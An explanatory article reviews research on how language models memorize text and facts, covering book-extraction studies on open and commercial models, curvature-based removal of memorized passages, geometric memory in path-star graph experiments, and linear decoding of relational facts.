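In copyright lawsuits, authors have described language models as giant copy machines, while companies have answered that the weights contain only statistical correlations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims on 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used as training data. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest deliberately, including popular novels, obscure titles and works by authors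 who were suing Meta.

### Measuring recitation

The usual test gives a model 50 tokens from a book, lets it pick the most probable token at each step, and checks whether the next 50 tokens match the book exactly. The result is a plain yes or no. In practice, though, models often pick their tokens partly at random, so Cooper and colleagues computed the probability of the exact continuation:

p = P(x₅₁ | x₁…x₅₀) × P(x₅₂ | x₁…x₅₁) × … × P(x₁₀₀ | x₁…x₉₉).

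Each factor is the probability the model assigns to the book's next token, given the correct tokens before it. A single pass over the 100 tokens yields all 50 factors, so nobody has to generate thousands of continuations and count the matches.

Small differences in the probability of each token greatly change the chance of reciting the whole continuation. A model that gives every correct token a 99% probability has a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of reciting all 50 tokens. At 90% per token, which would still look confident at any single step, the chance is 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%. At 50%, it is about one in a quadrillion.

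Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. To check that a model couldn't reach this threshold by luck, they tested books that were not in the models' training data. In one novel published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama models, no passage except the copyright notice and some popular quotations reached even 10⁻¹³%. Phi 4, whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could recite only a few famous quotations in an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King James Bible.

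The measure is also strict in that one misplaced comma makes a continuation fail. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) extends the measure to nearly exact text.

### A few books almost whole, most hardly at all

Cooper and colleagues repeated the test about every ten characters through each book. They calculated coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. With Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The table shows coverage at higher thresholds, with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, for comparison.

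| Model | Book | Coverage at p ≥ 1% | At p ≥ 10% | At p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

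Llama 3.1 70B also memorized George Orwell's *1984* from beginning to end, but its coverage of most of the 200 books was below 2%. Across random passages from Books3, it could recite only about 0.6%. The few books it memorized almost entirely are exceptions that this average hides.

For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 70B generate the whole book from a six-token opening, "Mr. and Mrs. D". After the first few thousand tokens, the prompt consisted of the model's own output, except for chapter headings, which the researchers added because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers call this an extreme case.

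Commercial chatbots can recite books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four models that were on the market in 2025. Counting only long stretches of near-exact text, they recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. We can't use these figures to compare how much the models memorized, because the settings differed and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, which doesn't show whether the rest of the book is in its weights. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less.

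Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the unevenness. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had memorized the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which contain lines widely quoted online. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models from three companies memorize the same parts of the same books.

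*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) tested the effect of repetition by inserting new passages into the training of Pythia models, whose training data is public. After a passage had appeared once, even the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite at most about 12 tokens of it. Larger models need fewer repetitions, and *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes large transformers that learn a random binary sequence from one presentation after practice on other random sequences. This differs greatly from ordinary training on text, but it shows that the transformer architecture doesn't always require repetition to memorize a sequence.

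Repetition can't fully explain recitation, since models of similar size differ greatly on the same book. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, though the developers of Qwen and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they trained on Books3.

### Looking for a paragraph in the weights

If a model can recite a paragraph, the information must be somewhere in its weights. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) looks for it in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model that could recite 442 of the 13,450 paragraphs examined.

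Stoehr and colleagues first replaced one token at a time in the 50-token opening used as the cue. In one paragraph, after "email" was replaced with a random token, the model reproduced only the next 5 tokens exactly instead of 50, although the word was about 20 tokens before the continuation. One attention head in an early layer focused on distinctive, rare tokens like this one. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a signature from a paragraph's rare words and use it to look up the rest. The signature would then be a key in the sense of the outer-product memory.

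They then selected the 0.1% of weights that, if adjusted, would most disrupt recitation while leaving other text alone. Fine-tuning only these weights suppressed the memorized paragraphs at least as well as fine-tuning all of them, but fine-tuning a random 0.1% did not work. This supports the archive view, but Stoehr and colleagues found it difficult to remove memorized paragraphs without also changing how the model continued others. Also, if some of the selected weights help process the cue, changing them could make a paragraph unreachable without erasing it.

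Huang and colleagues doubt that any weights are dedicated to recitation. They replaced hidden states in the opening of a memorized passage, one at a time, with states from unrelated text. If the opening alone retrieved the passage, every later token should depend on it, but only some did. They conclude that the model produces the other tokens through ordinary language modelling. The test may miss some dependence, because a token could depend on several redundant states or on the part of the passage already recited.

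Their experiment compared how well models memorized original passages and versions with the tokens in random order. The models memorized less of the scrambled versions in all but one of the comparisons. If a model stored each passage under a unique label, both versions should be about equally easy to store. Recitation therefore seems to build on what a model has already learned about language.

Other studies have not settled on a location either. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that some studies point to early layers, while another reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), removing the neurons that contribute to one memorized sequence often affects the recitation of others. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) found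 that the parts of a network that start a recitation can also continue it, but some other parts can only continue it.

### Separating recitation by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looks for what memorized passages have in common, instead of searching for one passage at a time. The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. Its curvature in a given direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights, is how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move that way.

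The loss on a memorized passage curves sharply in some directions, because small changes to the weights in those directions ruin the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so averaging over many passages makes them look flat compared with directions that the passages share. Suppose 1,000 passages each have a direction of their own, with a curvature of 1 for that passage and 0 for all the others. The average curvature in each direction is only 0.001. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of just 0.05, but if it has that curvature for every passage, its average is fifty times as high.

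To apply this to a weight matrix W, Merullo and colleagues estimated two averages from about 20 million tokens of text:

A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ,

where a is the vector entering the matrix and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector leaving it. They then rewrote W in terms of the eigenvectors vⱼ of A and uᵢ of G, which are the perpendicular directions in which these vectors vary:

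W = Σ Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, with Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ.

Each piece of this sum is an outer product, like a fact in the toy memory, but it need not belong to a single passage. Its estimated curvature is the eigenvalue of uᵢ multiplied by that of vⱼ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They did this to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. The edit didn't require a list of passages to forget, although the researchers had used some memorized passages to choose the layers.

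| Test | Score before | Score after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Completing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
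| True-or-false logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The two trivia rows are the most informative about parametric memory. The edit damaged recall from the weights much more than the ability to find an answer in a supplied text. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations tested, fell by 78%, while accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points.

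In one arithmetic problem about sheep, the edited model followed the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized sums or exact calculation needs weights that little else uses.

The edited model kept generating text where it could no longer recite the original. Given the first words of *Harry Potter*, it still produced "Privet Drive" but then added "London", which is not in the sentence. The model did not make this small, confident error in wording before the edit.

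The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring memorized passages back. Another way to find the relevant weights, without estimating curvature, is to look for the weakest components of the matrices. Removing those components reduced recitation of the training passages to 3.0% and of the quotations to 17.5%.

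Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found a similar separation in image classifiers that had to memorize 500 images of random noise. In the first layer, they could reduce accuracy on the noise to below 30% while preserving nearly all the accuracy on real images. In the last layer, this was not possible. With mislabelled images, the result also depended on which data they used to estimate the curvature. The method weakens memorization in general, and they stress that it can't make a network forget one chosen example.

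### Exact words from shared weights

Overlapping storage can still produce exact text because the model picks a single token at each step. As in the toy memory, interference makes no difference as long as the correct answer still ranks first. The correct token is then added to the text and becomes part of the cue for the next one, so slightly imprecise retrieval doesn't alter the text. If the model picks a wrong token, the cue changes, and the recitation may turn into a plausible paraphrase.

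A model can also produce a passage word for word without having stored it. Huang and colleagues examined passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model seemed to have memorized from very few occurrences. More than half were templates, and the prompt had usually supplied the parts that vary. Others were number series or repeating patterns. The model could produce some of the passages word for word even in a version saved before they appeared in its training data.

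A better test for separate records is whether developers can delete one passage without disturbing the rest. Models with ordinary training have not passed this test cleanly, but that may be because of how they are trained. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) gave each repeated sequence an identifier that activated its own set of neurons during training. Memorized text collected in those neurons, where it was easier to remove without harming the model's general command of language. A model trained this way and an ordinary one could recite the same page, so recitation alone doesn't show whether a model stores the text as a separate record.

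## Memorising a graph link by link

In a recitation test, a model only has to repeat text it has seen. Lookup and geometry are easier to tell apart when the answer follows from many stored facts together and no training example states it. A model that stored each fact as a separate record would have to look up one record after another, while a model that stored a map could read off the answer directly. Noroozizadeh and colleagues built such a test, in which the facts are the links of a graph (a set of nodes joined in pairs).

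### A star with thousands of arms

The graph, called a path-star graph, has a root in the middle and many separate paths of equal length running outwards. Each path ends in a node called a leaf. Every node is its own token, so its name gives no clue to which path it is on.

The model learns from two kinds of example. In a link example, the prompt is one node and the answer is a node next to it. These examples cover every link in the graph, in both directions. In a path example, the prompt is a leaf and the answer is the first step from the root towards that leaf. The researchers gave path examples for 75% of the paths and tested the model on the rest. So for a test path, the model has seen each link on its own but has never seen the leaf paired with the first step.

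A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch named the first step correctly for up to 100% of unseen paths, on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes with paths of 6 to 10 steps. With 10,000 paths to choose from, a random guess would be right 0.01% of the time. Accuracy was lower on some graphs, but still well above chance. Mamba models could also do the task.

This was unexpected, because Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed path-star graphs to make language models fail. In their task, the prompt lists the links of a new graph each time, and the model must write out the path to a given leaf. During training the model always sees the correct path so far, so it can get every step after the first by following the only link that leads onwards. It never learns the first step, and at test time it picks a path at random. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure on graphs with only 2 to 20 paths.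 Frydenlund, in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, showed that models can learn the task with the usual training method, so the failure is less fundamental than it first seemed. Still, the same kind of model does much better when the graph is stored in its weights.

Models succeeded on large graphs only when they were trained on the links in both directions. A model trained on only the outward links failed, which the researchers connect with the reversal curse.

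### Why chained lookup is hard to learn

If the model stored the links in a lookup table, it would find the first step to a leaf by looking up the node before the leaf, then the node before that, and so on until it reached a neighbour of the root. It would have to do all this internally, before producing any tokens.

Each lookup is easy, but learning to chain them is hard because training corrects only the final answer. A model that has learned to chain four of five lookups still names the wrong node, and its loss is no lower than if it had guessed, so the gradient doesn't reflect its progress. Since the number of ways to combine the steps grows exponentially with the length of the path, Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect the training time to grow exponentially as well.

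Other experiments on learning to combine steps support this argument, but nobody has proved it for this task. Most existing proofs show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which leaves open whether this one is.

The researchers therefore tried to force the model to rely on lookup. They froze the embeddings at their random starting values, so training could change only the layers in between. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model had not learned to find the first step.

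They call this evidence preliminary. Each embedding has 384 entries, so freezing the embeddings on a graph of 50,000 nodes also fixes about 19 million weights, nearly half of the total. The model might perform poorly because it has that many fewer weights to adjust, rather than because of the type of memory.

### Two definitions of memory

In a summary for lay readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare lookup to a table listing pairs of neighbouring countries, and geometric memory to an atlas. For the formal definitions, let f(u)[v] be the model's logit for node v when the prompt is node u, and let Φ(u) be the embedding of u.

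A model has memorized a graph associatively if f(u)[v] is high only when a link joins u and v. In the simplest case,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all links (a, b).

This is the outer-product memory again, with one node's embedding as the key and its neighbour's as the value. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly orthogonal. All the information about the graph is in W.

A model has memorized a graph geometrically if f(u)[v] reflects how close u and v are over several steps, even when no link joins them. In the simplest case,

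f(u)[v] = Φ(u)·Φ(v).

There is no W here, so the positions of the embeddings have to carry the facts. (A broader version of the definition also covers models whose logits show only the links themselves, provided that a classifier could extract the longer distances from the embeddings.)

The path-star task is much easier with a geometry in which all the nodes on a path have embeddings close to one shared vector, with a different vector for each path. The model can then compare the leaf with the root's neighbours and pick the best match. This takes one round of comparison, however long the path is. The output layer already makes this kind of comparison, and in these models its output vectors are the embeddings.

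The trained embeddings had roughly this arrangement. A leaf's embedding was more similar to the embedding of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. This was also true for paths that the researchers had held back for testing.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval as precise from an associative memory and approximate from a geometric one. An associative memory holds only the links that were in the data, while a geometric memory gives some score to any two nodes that lie close together, whether or not the data linked them.

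### Why not a lookup table?

Both kinds of memory can fit the training links perfectly, so something else must lead training to produce the geometric kind. Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered four likely reasons and rejected all of them.

Training on individual links is enough to produce a geometry. To test whether the model needs practice at finding paths to build a map, the researchers trained models on the links alone. The same clusters appeared, and they were very pronounced in Mamba. When the researchers then trained these models to name the first step, accuracy on unseen paths became high but soon fell again.

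The model should have room for a table, so a lack of space probably doesn't explain the geometry. Based on the result of Nichani and colleagues, a matrix with 384 × 384 ≈ 147,000 weights should hold about that many associations, and storing 50,000 links in both directions requires only 100,000. The researchers also showed directly that a table fits in small models of graphs with about 15 nodes. These models memorized every link when the embeddings were frozen and one layer was trainable. When the embeddings were trainable, the same models formed a geometry, even without weight decay or dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorization.

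In the small models, gradient descent did not find the geometry more easily than lookup. Lookup took 2 steps and geometry about 100, or about 200 in some runs. These runs are not directly comparable, because the lookup runs used a learning rate of 0.1, at which no geometry formed, and the geometry runs used lower rates. The lookup models also had embeddings 512 entries wide. With 32 entries, lookup took roughly 500 steps on two of the graphs, so lookup is easier to find in a wide enough model but not in every model.

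The last of the four explanations is that the geometry is more compact than a table. A table needs about |E| log₂|V| bits, where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of nodes. A geometry needs |V| m log₂Δ bits, where m is the number of dimensions and Δ the number of distinguishable positions along each. A ring of 1,000 nodes has 1,000 links, so a table takes about 10,000 bits, or 20,000 if it lists each link in both directions. Two coordinates per node, with 500 positions each, take about 18,000 bits, so the geometry saves little or nothing. Ordinary language is different, because words follow patterns that a table would have to spell out case by case.

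Noroozizadeh and colleagues call the part that remains unexplained the memorization puzzle. They acknowledge that a subtler pressure, such as a preference for solutions where the loss is flat, may still explain it.

Their further experiments show that the geometry does not always form. On a ring of 15 nodes, a small model formed it when its embeddings started very small. When the embeddings started fifty times as large and the learning rate was low, the same model ended up with a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate or strong weight decay brought the geometry back. Large random embeddings are nearly orthogonal from the start, and small corrections barely move them, so it seems plausible that the layer in between has to store the links instead.

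### Broad patterns and fine detail

The researchers use a simpler model to partly explain where the geometry comes from. The model is in the style of Node2Vec, an established method for turning a graph's nodes into vectors. It has only embeddings and scores each pair of nodes by their dot product, so it can't use a lookup table of the usual kind.

The account starts from the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Like any symmetric matrix, it is a sum of outer products,

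A = Σ λᵢeᵢeᵢᵀ,

where the vectors eᵢ are its eigenvectors and the numbers λᵢ its eigenvalues. The matrix Aˡ counts the walks of l steps between each pair of nodes, and its eigenvalues are those of A raised to the power l. The largest eigenvalues therefore matter more and more as the walks get longer. For a path of four nodes, the two positive eigenvalues are 1.618 and 0.618. The first is 2.6 times the second, but for walks of three steps the ratio is 18. So the top eigenvectors describe the overall layout of the graph, and the lower ones add the detail needed to tell exactly which nodes have a link.

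A bias towards the top eigenvectors is called a spectral bias. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training on single links is enough to produce one. If V is the matrix of embeddings, with one row per node, each training step changes it by

ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

Here η is the learning rate, D⁻¹A contains the correct probabilities for each node's neighbours, and P contains the model's probabilities. At the start, C is close to the negative of the graph Laplacian, and C's eigenvalues are essentially zero or negative. Each step therefore shrinks the embeddings along nearly every eigenvector, and faster along those that carry fine detail. For example, shrinking by 1% per step would leave 61% after 50 steps, but shrinking by 10% would leave 0.5%. As P changes, the eigenvalues of C for the broad patterns rise to zero, so the embeddings stop shrinking along those directions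 and keep the broad patterns.

In earlier theories, this bias depended on a bottleneck (such as narrow embeddings), explicit regularization, or training on longer routes. None of these was present here. The embeddings had 100 dimensions, far more than the small graphs had nodes, yet the model used only two dimensions for a ring.

The derivation is informal and assumes that the matrices involved keep the same eigenvectors throughout training, which the researchers observed but could not prove. It also doesn't explain why a transformer learns a geometry rather than a lookup table, which is the main question, because the simpler model it analyses can't build a lookup table. The transformers' geometries were less tidy than the simpler model's. Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that this is because transformers mix in some associative memory, but they can't yet measure how much of each kind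 of memory a deep model contains.

### A false link on a short path

A small example, not from the paper, shows how keeping only broad patterns can create a false fact. In the path 1–2–3–4, the only links are 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. The table gives the score λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + … for four pairs of nodes, using one, two or all four eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

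| Eigenvectors kept | 1–2 (real) | 2–3 (real) | 1–3 (false) | 1–4 (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| All 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With all four eigenvectors, the scores equal the adjacency matrix, so the memory is exact. With two, the score falls steadily with distance, as in the definition of geometric memory, and the real links still rank above the false ones. With the top eigenvector alone, the real link 1–2 and the false link 1–3 both score 0.36, because nodes 2 and 3 have the same entry in that eigenvector.

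If we query this last memory for a neighbour of node 1, softmax gives nodes 2 and 3 equal probability at any scale. Neither can get more than 50%, so the false answer can't dominate and isn't a confident error in that sense, though the model could still state it without hedging.

The cut-off in this example is an arbitrary choice, whereas Noroozizadeh and colleagues found geometries in models with no limit on rank. Their small models also recalled the links correctly, having been trained until they gave a node's neighbours higher probabilities than any other node. A geometry and correct recall can therefore coexist, perhaps because the fine detail survives somewhere in the model even when the broad patterns dominate the embeddings.

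The paper suggests that geometric memory "may also hallucinate associations" and cites experiments in which models made false inferences from shared structure, but it does not test whether a geometry causes errors. It also suggests that geometric storage could make knowledge editing harder, and gives representation shattering as an example.

### From graphs to ordinary facts

No other group seems to have repeated the path-star experiment at full size. *Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, describes a small attempt with mixed results. A model trained on a graph of 1,111 nodes reached about 60% accuracy on unseen paths. On much smaller graphs with three branches at the root, accuracy was 0% at every path length, whether or not the embeddings were frozen. When the model only had to name the first step, it ended training at 100% with trainable embeddings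 and 33% with frozen ones, which is chance for three branches. This resembles the original result, but the model with frozen embeddings had reached 100% earlier in training. The node counts also fit trees that branch at every level, not path-star graphs.

Poveda found no clear match between the embeddings and the graph's eigenvectors either, but used a different measure from the original paper. In *Geometric Memory*, Poveda (2026) reports that a larger trial ran out of computing credits after only about an eighth of its planned training. It had reached 100% on the training paths and 0% on the test paths by then, but these scores are weak evidence of how a full run would end.

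Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their result may not extend beyond the purely symbolic tasks and small to mid-sized models they studied. When they added branches along the paths, accuracy was still above chance, but the task became much harder if the test paths lay in parts of the graph where the model had never practised finding paths. In natural language, entities can span several tokens, and texts express the same relation in many ways. Pretrained models have given mixed results on questions that need two stored facts, such as the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace.

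The graph also has only one kind of link, whereas ordinary facts involve many relations. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) criticises some earlier theory of associative memory for leaving relations out. Many facts also hardly depend on one another. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative view sufficient for these facts and think the geometric view becomes necessary only when facts are interdependent.

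*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from ordinary knowledge by studying orderings, in which A ranks above B and B above C, so A must rank above C. If a model holds the items as points along a line, distant pairs should be easier to compare, because small errors in position matter less, but if it chains together separate statements, they should be harder, because each extra step can introduce an error.

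Russin and colleagues asked language models to compare familiar items, such as countries by population, with no supporting text. They also asked the models to compare the heights of invented people, and put the heights of neighbouring pairs in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy on the familiar items was higher when the two items were further apart in the ranking, while accuracy on the invented people was lower. Forty people showed the same reversal when they compared items from an order they had memorized and from a new one in front of them.

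The researchers also trained small transformers on data in which one ordering was very common. When the prompt stated the reverse ordering and the models had to answer immediately, they mostly followed the memorised order. With enough intermediate reasoning steps, they moved towards the order in the prompt.

These results fit the view that models directly read off relations stored in their weights but chain relations given in a prompt. They are weaker evidence about how the weights store the familiar items, because a lookup table of population figures with a small random error in each entry would also make distant pairs easier to compare.

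## Storing a person's facts in one vector

Facts about a person involve several relations, such as birthplace, occupation, native language and mother. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* extends the idea of geometric memory from graphs to this case. In its account, a subject's embedding is a superposition of the vectors for all of the subject's attributes, and a small MLP selects the one that corresponds to the given relation.

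### One person, three relations

Suppose a model has to store three facts about Marie Curie: her birthplace (Warsaw), her occupation (physicist) and her native language (Polish). Each attribute gets a code of four entries, all 1 or −1:

- Warsaw = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- physicist = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- Polish = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Curie's embedding consists of these three codes end to end, followed by a zero. A relation's embedding is zero everywhere except in its last entry, which is 1 for birthplace, 2 for occupation and 3 for native language. When a prompt asks for Curie's occupation, attention adds the two embeddings together:

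(1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1; 2).

The MLP must now keep the second block and erase the other two. For block ℓ and relation number j, it computes a penalty p = 2|ℓ − j| and replaces each entry x of the block with

ReLU(x − p) − ReLU(−x − p),

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The second block has a penalty of 0, so its entries stay as they were. The first and third blocks have a penalty of 2, and since x is only ever 1 or −1, both terms become zero. The sum of the three blocks is (1, −1, 1, −1), the code for physicist.

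Nothing in this MLP concerns Curie. It would work equally well for anyone whose embedding has the same layout.

Putting the codes end to end is a simple form of superposition, because it is the same as adding three vectors that use separate coordinates. A trained model can mix the attributes across coordinates, as long as it can still separate them.

### Moving the facts into the embeddings

Theorem 4.1 of the paper generalizes the example to N subjects and R relations. It states that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with an embedding dimension of

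d = 6R log₂N + 1

and an MLP whose width is proportional to R log N. Each code has 6 log₂N entries. There are N codes whose dot products with one another never exceed 4.5 log₂N, while each code's dot product with itself is 6 log₂N, so the right attribute always gets the highest score. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, d is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 entries.

Nichani and colleagues kept the embeddings random and fixed because the whole network shares them, so they can't be tuned for any single memory inside it. The attention or MLP weights must then store the facts, and the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of facts, apart from logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues left open whether embeddings chosen for the task could do better.

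Learned embeddings make the MLP much smaller, but they don't reduce the total number of parameters needed to store the facts. The embedding table in the example has 4,096 × 1,153 ≈ 4.7 million entries for 65,536 facts, or about 72 per fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* states that the "total parameter count is similar" in the two schemes. Learned embeddings do reduce computation, because for each token a model reads only one row of its embedding table but multiplies by an entire MLP matrix.

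### What training finds

A theorem like this shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. The researchers therefore trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations. All the relations drew their answers from the same pool of 4,096 attributes, so different questions could have the same answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with the input embeddings frozen at random values.

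With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall at every number of relations tested, whereas frozen embeddings needed 512 dimensions for 16 relations. The gap widened with the number of subjects, N. For 8 relations, the dimension d needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of N when the embeddings were learned. When they were frozen, d grew roughly in proportion to N if the MLP's width was fixed, and to √N if the width was 4d. In both frozen cases, the number of MLP weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of facts, because it is proportional to d when the width is fixed and to d² when the width is 4d.

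A rough count shows where the numbers are. At 128 dimensions, the learned input table has about 524,000 entries and the MLP about 131,000 weights. At 512 dimensions, the MLP of the frozen model has about 2.1 million. (The researchers tried only a few sizes, so these are not minimums, and the count leaves out attention and the output vectors.)

To find out what the learned embeddings contained, the researchers fitted one linear map per relation, from a subject's embedding to the vector of the correct attribute, and tested it on other subjects. Given enough dimensions, the maps recovered the attributes almost perfectly from learned embeddings but did no better than chance on frozen ones.

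They then used the maps to make small changes to what the model had stored about a subject, each meant to replace the attribute for one relation. In models with enough capacity, the answer about that relation usually changed as intended, and the other answers about the subject stayed the same. The researchers tried several versions of each intervention and reported the best, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

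The last experiment is the most convincing. The researchers replaced all the facts with new random ones and froze the trained model, including its MLP. They then computed a new embedding for each subject, choosing the shortest vector from which the existing linear maps would recover the new attributes. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of the questions about the new facts. If the MLP had stored the old facts, accuracy would have stayed near chance, as it did for the models trained with frozen embeddings.

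### Mistakes in a vector that is too short

When the embeddings have too few dimensions, a subject's attributes have to share coordinates and interfere with each other. At 48 dimensions and 16 relations, accuracy fell to 59%. In 84% of the errors, the model gave the right subject's attribute for the wrong relation. Random wrong answers would do this 0.37% of the time, and a frozen model with similar accuracy did it in 39% of its errors.

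Nichani and colleagues found the opposite mistake in their "hallucination" stage, when the model follows the relation and ignores the subject. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) shows that this stage depends on the training method. A model trained with an idealized version of Muon, a recent alternative to ordinary gradient descent, learns about subjects and relations at nearly the same pace.

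At 48 dimensions, the model gave on average about 36% of its probability to the correct attribute and 34% to the subject's other attributes combined. Most of its mix-ups were therefore probably not confident errors, as measured by token probability, though some could have been.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* compares the errors to a language model's confusing one capital city with another. The comparison seems weak because a model that names the wrong capital has the right relation but the wrong subject, and less than 3% of the errors at 48 dimensions were answers that belonged to a subject with a similar embedding. The shared pool of attributes also makes relations easy to confuse, whereas in a real model other factors discourage answering "physicist" when someone asks where Curie was born.

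### Relations as linear maps

If a subject's vector contains its attributes in superposition, a linear map should be able to extract each of them. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, had already looked for such maps in pretrained models, mainly GPT-J. They approximated everything the model does between the subject's hidden state s and its final hidden state by

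F(s) ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W gives how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of s changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects. The vector b is a constant for the relation, and the scaling factor β compensates for W's tendency to underestimate the changes.

The researchers tested 47 relations, using only facts the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear formula gave the same answer as the full model for most subjects. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method they tried matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J could name the executives of 69 companies. The researchers suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

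The formula can also recover a true fact when the model gives a false answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J misleading prompts, such as one that stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asked the model to complete the sentence again. The model ranked the correct answer first 2% of the time, while the linear formula, applied to the subject's hidden state, did so 54% of the time. The model had the right information about the subject and still produced the wrong answer, so a false answer does not prove that the weights lack the true one. But these errors came from misleading prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens without them.

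Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the map for each relation to the subjects of all the others. They found that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country that a capital city or a dish belongs to, so it would be wrong to picture a separate matrix for each relation.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the formula for capitals gave 12 correct answers. It still gave 12 when the researchers replaced its βWs term with the one from the formula for largest cities. The constant b seems to specify the relation, such as capital or largest city, while the other term supplies information about the country.

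In the same model, the linear formula matched the full model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. Rohweder and colleagues could partly predict such differences without using the relation. They measured how strongly a subject's hidden state pointed to the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for". Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the formula's success. So the formula seems to work best for attributes that already stand out in the subject's vector.

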